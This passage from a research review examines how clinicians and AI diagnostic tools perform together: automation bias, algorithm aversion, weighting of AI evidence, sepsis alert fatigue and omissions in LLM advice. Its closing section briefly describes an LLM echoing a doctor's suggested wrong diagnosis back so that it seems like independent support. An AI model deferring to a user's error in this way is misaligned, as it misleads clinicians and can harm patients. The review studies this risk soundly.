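Nearly all of these results come from written cases or stored images. According to *Large Language Model Evidence Gaps in Clinical Medicine*, only 22.7% of 4,609 clinical studies of LLMs from 2022 to 2025 used data from real patients, and just 19 were prospective randomised trials. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits from combining clinicians with AI, but that researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

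Written cases probably favour the AI most. Goh and colleagues note that clinicians had already selected and summarised the information in their vignettes, so the trial did not test whether GPT-4 could interview a patient or decide what to look for. The study of laypeople, in which the chatbots did far better without their users, suggests how much this matters. A vignette study can therefore exaggerate how far a pair falls below the AI. It is less likely to distort the comparison between clinicians with and without AI, because both groups read the same summary.

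Many studies are also very small. *Performance Gains of LLMs With Humans in a World of LLMs Versus Humans* (McCullum, Agassi and colleagues, 2025) found 1,567 studies comparing LLMs with human experts. In a sample of 59, half had two experts or fewer, and nearly 80% had fewer than ten. One unusually good or bad doctor can decide the result of such a study. Trials with more doctors often have few cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of GPT-4 for decisions about patients' care, had 92 physicians but only five cases.

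Studies that compare doctors with an LLM don't measure how the two perform together, and most studies of pairs don't test the AI alone. The experiments that test the clinician, the AI and the pair may not be typical. Researchers might be more likely to test an AI alone when they expect it to do well, which would make it look more common than it is for a pair to do worse than its better member.

Another objection is that the people in these experiments had little chance to learn how to use the AI. In the GPT-4 trial, 29 of the 50 physicians used chatbots less than once a month, and eight had never used one. Physicians who used them more often scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while the others gained nothing. But both groups were too small to show that experience caused the difference.

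In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis with this objection in mind. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only ten papers included a set-up with feedback. The pair's average result against its better member was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No experiment tested the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

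Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what people and AI can achieve together. They may be right about the potential, but many clinicians work in conditions closer to those of the experiments without feedback, so the pessimistic results could be more realistic for them. A radiologist, for example, may not learn for years, if ever, that a scan they cleared showed an early cancer.

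The broadest objection is that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that most experiments reduce a clinician's work to accepting or rejecting an AI's answer. Real clinicians may accept part of a recommendation, or use the AI's explanation to discuss a decision with a patient or colleague. A wrong diagnosis from the AI might also prompt a doctor to order a useful test or see the patient again sooner, which an experiment that scores only the diagnosis would count as harm. But wrong advice can also lead to needless tests and treatment, so the diagnostic score could overstate or understate the harm to patients.

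MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, an LLM that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. The tool did not make diagnoses of rheumatic conditions more accurate, but it reduced the time per case. A hospital with long waiting lists could reasonably want such a tool. It might even accept a pair that is slightly less accurate than the AI alone, if the clinician also does things the AI cannot, such as examining the patient.

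A malignant meld is harder to justify in this way, because either member would decide better alone. The time saved would have to be worth the extra errors. Gong (2026), in a review of AI and clinicians' workload, links software that writes up consultations to less mental effort and less burnout, but the evidence comes from a few studies of clinicians who volunteered to use it early. The benefit also comes from reducing paperwork, and a hospital can use that software without using AI for diagnosis.

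## When clinicians accept wrong advice

Automation bias raises w, the chance in the 1,000-case example that a clinician gives up a correct answer when the AI's answer is wrong. A clinician who has a high w and also misses many of the AI's useful corrections can form a malignant meld with the AI.

Automation bias can cause errors of commission and omission, as *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains. A doctor who treats a disease because the AI wrongly suggested it makes an error of commission, and a nurse who doesn't check on a patient because no alert came makes an error of omission.

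### How wrong advice takes hold

Suppose that a woman arrives at an emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath. She has a blood clot in her lung, but the AI suggests pneumonia. The mistake could become the doctor's own in four steps:

1. The suggestion appears on the screen before the doctor has settled on a diagnosis.
2. The doctor starts from pneumonia and asks whether it fits, instead of asking what could explain the symptoms.
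3. The doctor asks about cough and fever and orders a chest X-ray, but doesn't ask about a recent long flight or a swollen calf, which would point to a clot.
4. The X-ray shows a faint shadow that could mean several things. The doctor takes it for pneumonia.

The doctor has now checked the advice and found support for it, but the check was much weaker than it seemed because the advice influenced which evidence the doctor collected and how they read it.

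The idea that advice narrows the search for evidence comes from aviation research. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, cites Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they already have. This bias grows when advice is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. For example, a doctor can look up a drug dose in seconds but has no quick way to confirm what a faint shadow on a scan means.

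Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, give an example of the last step. Their AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and an LLM explained the diagnosis by pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match. The mole was unusual, so the explanation was plausible. Xu and colleagues suggest that naming a feature can lead people to see ambiguous details as support for the AI's answer.

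Clinicians accepted wrong advice from software before LLMs. *Black Box Warning* also describes an older study of software that reads ECGs. When the software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the reading in about a quarter of cases, and about 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. In another study, false alerts from prescribing software increased the number of prescribing errors.

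### How far accuracy falls

Four experiments show how much harm wrong advice can do, although they did not all compare it with the same thing.

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a grade for each image, but the researchers had simulated the product. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system look credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

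Jabbour and colleagues ran their study of biased AI, described earlier, between April 2022 and January 2023, when LLMs were barely in medical use. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine written cases and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They had no AI for the first two. For the next six they saw AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one.

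In the Lahore trial mentioned earlier, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model that is now well out of date. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

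| Experiment | Comparison | Score in the comparison | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, inexperienced radiologists | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch, moderately experienced | Correct advice | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch, very experienced | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Jabbour, hospital clinicians | No AI | 73% | About 62% |
| Qazi and colleagues, diagnostic reasoning | Error-free advice | 84.9% | 73.3%, with errors in half the cases |

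The radiologists' scores fell the most, but that drop is the difference between their scores with good advice and with bad advice. If good advice raised their scores, the difference between bad advice and no advice would be smaller.

The radiologists also gave the wrong grade to about a fifth of the mammograms on which the simulated AI was right. The AI was right about 38 of the 50, or 76%. If the scores in the table applied to all 50, the inexperienced radiologists graded about 65% correctly, the moderately experienced 68% and the very experienced 73%, so all three groups would have done better by copying the AI every time. Accepting many wrong suggestions while also overriding correct ones can produce a malignant meld, but the figures don't show how the radiologists would have done alone.

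The raw gap in the Lahore trial was 11.6 points, or 14 after statistical adjustment. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the flawed-advice group did as well as the other group on its three unaltered cases, it still reached the correct diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Some physicians avoided the errors because they did not consult ChatGPT, which only about 70% of the participants in each group used, according to NEJM Clinician.

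Jabbour's study is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to install an AI, because it measured how accurate clinicians were without AI. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased one lowered it by 11.3, mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. If a hospital's model behaved like the biased one for more than about 20% of patients and like the standard one for the rest, clinicians would do worse than without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

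Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the fourth experiment, which also had an unaided baseline. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They had no AI help for some cases, and for others they saw the AI's predicted chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, or both.

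Morey, Rayo and Woods measured how much more concern participants showed for patients who had an emergency than for other patients. They did not measure accuracy. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they report that this difference in concern improved by 53% to 67% with the most correct predictions and worsened by 96% to 120% with the most misleading ones.

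A fall of more than 100% is possible on this scale. Suppose that nurses without AI rate emergencies 3 points higher than other cases. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would close it, and a 120% loss would reverse it, so that the nurses worried slightly more about stable patients than about those in danger.

The AI struggled with some cases that participants found easy on their own, so its misleading predictions did harm where people least needed help. Morey and colleagues found that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. They suggest that the AI changed how participants thought about the patients, and do not think laziness or a conscious decision to defer to the AI explains the result. But nearly all the participants were students, so the study provides little evidence of how experienced intensive-care nurses would respond.

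Cases chosen because the AI was wrong can't establish a malignant meld, because the AI alone scores zero on them and the pair can't do worse than that. They can show only that clinicians would have decided better without the advice on those patients. Whether the pair does worse overall also depends on how often the AI is wrong.

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than some clinical systems are. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI, and the AI's displayed answer was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). In 477 assessments (9.1%), pathologists who had been wrong without the AI were right with it. Even if every wrong answer from the AI had led a pathologist to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, corrections would still have outnumbered these errors by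 almost four to one.

When an AI rarely makes mistakes, people may stop looking for them. The ten correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch's study were meant to create that kind of trust. An experiment that lasts an hour or two can't show how much a clinician's vigilance fades over months.

### Explanations and citations

Showing clinicians the AI's reasoning, so that they could spot its errors, did not prevent wrong advice from lowering their accuracy in Jabbour's study. Of the 457 clinicians, 226 saw explanations that marked the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. For the biased model, these areas had nothing to do with the disease. The researchers expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the prediction, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 without explanations.

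Explanations didn't help the nurses much either. When nurses could also see the AI's prediction, shown as a solid red bar, its notes on patient data barely changed their ratings, even if the data in the notes did not support the prediction.

Fluent explanations may make wrong advice more harmful. Xu and colleagues asked 623 laypeople to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. When the AI gave only a prediction and a confidence level, correct advice raised accuracy by 8.6 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.6. When an LLM explained the prediction in words, the gain grew to 13.4 points and the loss to 21.1. The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. People still gained 7.7 points on average, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. With a less accurate AI, the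 same explanations could have left them worse off.

Citations give a clinician something more concrete to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested citations with 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from CORA, an LLM system, along with its sources. They judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own.

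With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In the earlier formula, r was 0.64 and w was 0.35. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians did better with it than without it, but worse than CORA would have done alone.

Whether physicians changed their answers depended heavily on whether they thought CORA's citations supported its advice. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support in its sources kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported CORA kept theirs in 8 of 23. Apparent support also helped physicians accept correct advice. They adopted 77% of CORA's useful corrections when a source seemed to support the correction, and 34% when none did.

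Many physicians who accepted wrong advice had looked at the evidence and misjudged it, or had read a source that really did seem to favour the wrong answer. This makes the problem harder to fix than inattention, because telling doctors to check the sources won't help if the check misleads them.

However, Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign physicians to good and bad citations. Some physicians may have judged a source supportive because CORA's answer had already persuaded them, in which case the citation did not cause the change of mind. There were also only 48 of these cases, so reclassifying a few would noticeably change the percentages. But the errors were CORA's own rather than planted, so they are a better guide to the mistakes doctors would meet in practice.

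### Expertise and the order of advice

Experience gives clinicians some protection. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misjudged over half of those images. Training in AI is a weaker safeguard, since wrong advice did harm in the Lahore trial even though everyone had completed a course. The course may have reduced that harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

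Xu and colleagues found a much sharper contrast between experts and laypeople. Alongside the laypeople, they tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong advice barely affected the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with it. According to Xu, as reported by Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, clinicians compare the AI's explanation with a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople have nothing to compare it with and use it to form an opinion.

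That account is plausible, but the physicians' resistance may be less impressive than it looks. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers to lose. They were also slow to take good advice. Their accuracy rose to about 33% with the AI, although the AI alone was right about 79% of the time. People who are reluctant to change their first choice will resist bad advice even if they can't tell it from good. The physicians did often add the AI's suggestion lower on their list of three diagnoses, and the share of cases with the right disease somewhere on that list rose from 16% to about 60%.

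The laypeople also had an easier task than the physicians because they only had to choose between two answers. To compare levels of expertise fairly, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Part of this evidence depends on the researchers' definition of deference, which classed people as "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was right too. Someone who didn't know the correct diagnosis would meet that definition without trusting the AI, so the students' greater deference could partly reflect their more limited knowledge.

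Physicians were more deferential when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to see the AI's answer before or after giving theirs. Among physicians who received LLM explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. This fits the idea that experts resist bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis to compare them with. A physician who sees the AI's answer first lacks that comparison and is closer to the position of a layperson. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu calling the effect a form of automation bias.

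Seeing the AI's advice first made no clear difference to final accuracy for physicians or laypeople. Both groups did worse with the AI first when it was wrong, but extra deference also helps when the AI is right, as it usually was in this study. The explanations came from GPT-4V, an early model that could interpret images, so a current model might be more persuasive, more accurate or both.

Answering first doesn't fully protect clinicians from wrong advice either. The physicians in Chanda's study always recorded their own answer before they saw CORA's. When CORA contradicted a correct answer with a wrong one, they still gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48 cases.

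### What the AI leaves out

A doctor can check a wrong recommendation against a guideline or a test result, but to notice a missing one, they have to work out for themselves what a complete plan would contain, which is much of the work the AI was supposed to save.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how often AI advice has important omissions. They built 100 cases from real consultations at Stanford in which a primary care physician had sent a specialist a written question about a patient. A panel of physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for the harm that taking or omitting them could cause. The researchers then scored the recommendations of 20 LLMs and four clinical AI tools that search medical references before answering.

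Following the recommendations exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a doctor who checked the recommendations only for dangerous instructions would miss most of them. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks the same as a complete one.

The figure probably overstates how often patients would be harmed. The automated scoring often counted an action as missing if the AI had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without a reminder. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the AI systems. Even incomplete advice may therefore be better than none for a patient who can't see a specialist.

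The benchmark measures gaps in the AI's advice, not whether clinicians notice them, but a randomised study in the same paper gives some indication of whether they do. Wu and colleagues asked 101 generalist physicians in the United States to write management plans for six cases each. For two cases they could use only conventional resources, for two they had GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The physicians wrote better plans with access to AI, but still scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

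The physicians filled some of the gaps in GPT-5.4's advice. Adding all of its recommendations to their original plans would have produced better plans than either the originals or the advice alone, so the physicians must have contributed something the AI lacked. Their larger problem was leaving out good suggestions the AI had made. These physicians also had time to write full plans for the study, and busier doctors might add less.

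Risk scores create a similar problem. In the Ohio State study, misleading predictions led participants to rate emergencies as non-emergencies, even though they could see the patients' vital signs and laboratory results.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the Lahore trial may not show anything specific to AI. Doctors make worse decisions when they get false information, and those in the trial might have done just as badly if it had come from a colleague. The trial compared flawed AI advice with error-free AI advice, so it can't separate the effect of trusting a machine from the effect of being misinformed.

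To settle the question, researchers would need to give physicians identically worded wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague. If accuracy fell equally in both groups, the trial in Lahore would be evidence about misinformation in general. If it fell further in the AI group, the difference would measure how much more physicians trust an AI than a colleague. A group given no advice would show how much harm the wrong advice does from each source, and groups given correct advice would show whether physicians also accept good advice more readily from an AI.

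Jabbour's study came close to such a test, because its ninth case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. But every clinician saw that case last, after six with AI, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result. One case is also too few to compare fairly with six.

An unreliable AI will worsen doctors' decisions whether they trust it because it is a machine or would have believed the same advice from anyone. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If doctors trust machines too much, warnings about AI might help, but if they are bad at spotting false information in general, they need better ways to check any advice. An AI can also do more widespread harm than a colleague. A mistaken colleague misleads the few doctors who ask them, while a flaw in widely used software can mislead doctors in every hospital that has bought it.

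## When clinicians reject or misweigh good advice

Algorithm aversion lowers r, which in the 1,000-case example is the chance that a clinician sides with the AI when only the AI is right. A clinician who always overrode that AI would decide wrongly in all 170 cases where only the AI is right.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They then accepted its recommendation in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the 71 rejections that ended in a wrong diagnosis, so accepting its advice would not necessarily have helped. Overall, after seeing the AI's advice, the clinicians corrected 384 wrong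 diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones.

Clinicians may reject good advice from an AI because they have seen it make mistakes or because they are confident in their own expertise. They may also take the advice seriously but weigh it badly against their own opinion.

### Distrust after a mistake

People often reject an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a person, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* links this to the expectation that machines should be perfect. People who expect this take one error as proof that the system doesn't work, but tend to blame a person's error on circumstances.

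Almost any clinical AI would soon fail that test. The AI in the 1,000-case example is wrong 15% of the time, so it has an 80% chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten cases. A clinician who then stopped using it would go back to being wrong 20% of the time.

Clinicians who never learn the correct diagnosis may also overestimate how often the AI is wrong. Suppose each of the 1,000 cases is a yes-or-no question and the clinician blames every disagreement on the AI. They disagree on 290 cases, so the AI seems to be right 71% of the time, when it is actually right 85% of the time. In 170 of those 290 cases, the clinician was wrong.

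Not every study finds algorithm aversion. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* cites some studies in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, and others that found no difference. It adds that people form attitudes to algorithms early, and that these seem unrelated to how well the algorithm performs. The review *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* links aversion to opaque systems, a reduced sense of autonomy and social norms. A doctor may therefore distrust an AI without having seen it make a mistake.

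### Confidence in one's own expertise

Experts have more reason than trainees to overrule an AI, but they can still do it too often. In the ear study, professors accepted 66% of the recommendations that contradicted their first diagnosis, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When professors rejected advice, they were right in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 14 of 30 for senior residents and 8 of 48 for junior residents. These numbers are small, but the professors rejected advice more often than senior residents without being clearly better at choosing when to reject it.

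*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The doctors disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experts remained more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI was right, and more often changed to a wrong answer. The researchers tentatively attribute the experts' behaviour to algorithm aversion.

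Aversion doesn't explain all of these errors well. In about 9% of the changes, doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one when the AI's indication was correct, so they had initially agreed with the AI. In the ear study, 33 of the 46 correct diagnoses that clinicians changed to wrong ones had matched the AI's. Some of these clinicians may simply have judged the same image differently the second time.

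### Two readings of the same X-ray

Clinicians who trust an AI can still misjudge how much its opinion adds to their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, investigated this with the 227 radiologists mentioned earlier. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions:

- the X-ray alone
- the X-ray with the AI's predictions
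- the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, including vital signs and laboratory results
- the X-ray with both

The AI, CheXpert, analysed only the image and gave a probability for each possible abnormality. Before starting, the radiologists learned how accurate it was and saw its output for 50 example patients. In the main design, 159 radiologists saw each patient once. The other 68 assessed the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how its predictions changed each radiologist's estimates. The researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer, so "accuracy" here means agreement with experts who could be wrong.

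The main results cover cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest, both broad categories. The AI outperformed most of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The average hid both gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI's predictions when these put the chance of an abnormality close to zero, but worse when they fell in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and worsened the performance of those already confident that nothing was wrong.

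To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines the two opinions:

log-odds after advice = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and their own reading, and would count only what the AI adds to that reading. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own reading.

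For example, suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then provides new evidence that is eight times as likely when the abnormality is present as when it is absent. The odds should rise to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would estimate only about 34% and still think the abnormality was probably absent.

A radiologist whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still adjusts the estimate in the right direction, just not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that such a radiologist never does worse with the AI than without it. Underweighting alone can therefore leave the pair less accurate than the AI, but it can't produce a malignant meld or explain why the AI's predictions made some estimates worse.

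The harm came instead from the radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose that 20% of patients have an abnormality, and that the AI puts the chance at 40% because of a faint shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. If patients with such a shadow usually get a prediction above 40% when the abnormality is real, the AI's prediction should lower the radiologist's estimate. The radiologist raises it instead, because 40% is higher than 20%.

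Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by how the AI's evidence would look to someone who made this mistake. The table shows how many percentage points the error in the radiologists' probability estimates changed by with the AI, and how many it would have changed by for an ideal reader.

| How the AI's evidence would look | Share of assessments | Radiologists' error | Ideal reader's error |
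|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no stronger than it is | 25.1% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
| Right direction, but too strong | 52.4% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

Weighted by their shares, the radiologists' gains and losses almost exactly cancel out, which is why the average showed no benefit.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI's prediction was close to zero, which suggests that fear of liability was not making them reluctant to rule anything out. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people change their beliefs after AI advice, also found that participants gave the advice too little weight.

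CheXpert is an old model that gave only probabilities, so a system that also showed where the abnormality was might have helped more. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI.

### Which radiologists benefit

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 140 radiologists from the same experiment performed on 15 diagnostic tasks. On a 100-point scale, the AI raised one radiologist's average error by 1.3 points and lowered another's by 1.4, with the others in between. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the range was wider, from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

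Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, previous use of AI and skill without AI did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from it. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the benefit of AI on another, the relationship between the two was not statistically significant. A simpler analysis had suggested that weaker radiologists gained more, but it was misleading because a radiologist who does unusually badly on a case by chance will probably do better the next time, with or without AI.

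These results differ from those of the analysis of 52 clinical studies, in which junior clinicians gained more from AI than senior ones. In a meta-analysis of 3D mammography, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, neither junior nor senior radiologists improved significantly with AI. Seniority is therefore a poor basis for deciding who should get AI, at least in radiology.

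Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked at all 227 radiologists and added a measure of calibration, or how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy. Average accuracy across the 15 tasks rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Better-calibrated radiologists gained more than others of similar accuracy, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of calibration. Less accurate radiologists also gained more than others with similar calibration.

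This supports the idea that clinicians use advice better when they know their limits, but the evidence is fragile. Neither relationship was significant in a subset of 140 radiologists meant to match Yu's sample. Overconfident radiologists seemed to gain less than others, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### When most alerts are false

Ignoring an AI can also be a reasonable response to too many false alarms. After enough of them, hospital staff stop paying attention to any alerts, which they call alert fatigue.

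The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. By August 2025, 731 US hospitals were using its second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. With the threshold set to flag 60% of sepsis cases before onset, only 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis, depending on the health system.

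The University of Michigan had the lowest figure. Of its 32,642 encounters, 1,345 involved sepsis. The published rates imply that the model flagged about 800 of these, missed about 540, and raised false alarms in about 5,300 others. A nurse who assumed that every flagged patient was free of sepsis would be right 87% of the time, but would dismiss all 800 correct warnings. Dismissing every alert is a bad policy if missing a case does more than about seven times as much harm as an unnecessary check.

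The burden is heavier when the model keeps issuing alerts for the same patient. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. If each check took two minutes, finding one case could take up to 70 minutes. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that many trainee doctors found their hospital's sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

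Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, but an early false alarm can then mute a later warning that would have been correct. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 31,951 hospitalisations without showing staff its predictions. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospitalisation once, and 24 when they assessed predictions throughout the stay. When alerts were muted for eight hours after each one, the model's score for distinguishing at-risk patients fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

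An Epic spokesperson told the health reporter Vaidya that much of the research critical of its sepsis software tested first-generation models, and that hospitals can adapt the current one to their own patients. Tuttle and colleagues tested an unadapted version, so their results may understate how well the model can perform. But all four health systems in Wong's study had adapted it, and most of their alerts were still false.

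Patients may die when clinicians ignore alerts. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* pooled 36 studies and estimated that sepsis alerts reduced the risk of death by 29%. Only six were randomised, so other improvements in care may explain part of the reduction. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses received the alerts first and passed about 55% of them on to physicians. Mortality fell after the hospital introduced the system, and patients whose alerts reached a physician were more likely to get antibiotics on time.

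### Why more trust may not help

A clinician who ignores every alert decides as they would without the system, so alert fatigue alone doesn't create a malignant meld. But a nurse who dismisses alerts because most are false may still be reassured when there is no alert. At the threshold in Wong's study, 40% of sepsis cases had no prior alert. This nurse gains nothing from the correct alerts and may overlook patients they would otherwise have checked, so they could do worse than either the model alone or a nurse without it.

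The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight overall, but wrong predictions still misled them. In Yu's analysis, AI predictions within 20 points of the correct probability reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average, while the rare predictions that were more than 80 points off increased it by 16.8.

General advice to trust an AI more tends to raise both r and w, because clinicians become more willing to accept its answers whether they are right or wrong. Advice to trust it less tends to lower both. In the 1,000-case example, either can make a good pair worse:

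| Clinician | r | w | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice about trust | 0.5 | 0.2 | 861 |
| After advice to trust the AI more | 0.6 | 0.4 | 854 |
| After advice to trust the AI less | 0.3 | 0.1 | 839 |

The changes in r and w are invented, and other values could produce a gain. If the clinician and the AI were equally accurate alone, raising r and w by the same amount would change nothing.

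Trust can also change without any instruction. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists after their hospitals introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, which would raise r, or stopped checking it carefully, which would raise w. The study mainly measured agreement, so it can't show which happened.

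Clinicians with very different habits can also have the same agreement rate. Radiologists who rarely opened the AI's alerts for a closer look agreed with 81% of the clots it flagged, and so did those who opened them most often. A hospital that monitored only agreement could not tell which radiologists were ignoring the AI and which were checking it most carefully.

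## When the human's error changes the AI's answer

In Agarwal's chest X-ray experiment, the AI produced its predictions before any radiologist looked at the image, so a radiologist's mistake could not alter them. An LLM's answer, however, depends on what its user types. A doctor who leaves out a symptom, suggests a diagnosis or argues with a reply changes the advice, and the LLM can then repeat the doctor's own mistake in a way that seems like independent support.

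### How a wrong diagnosis comes back as a second opinion

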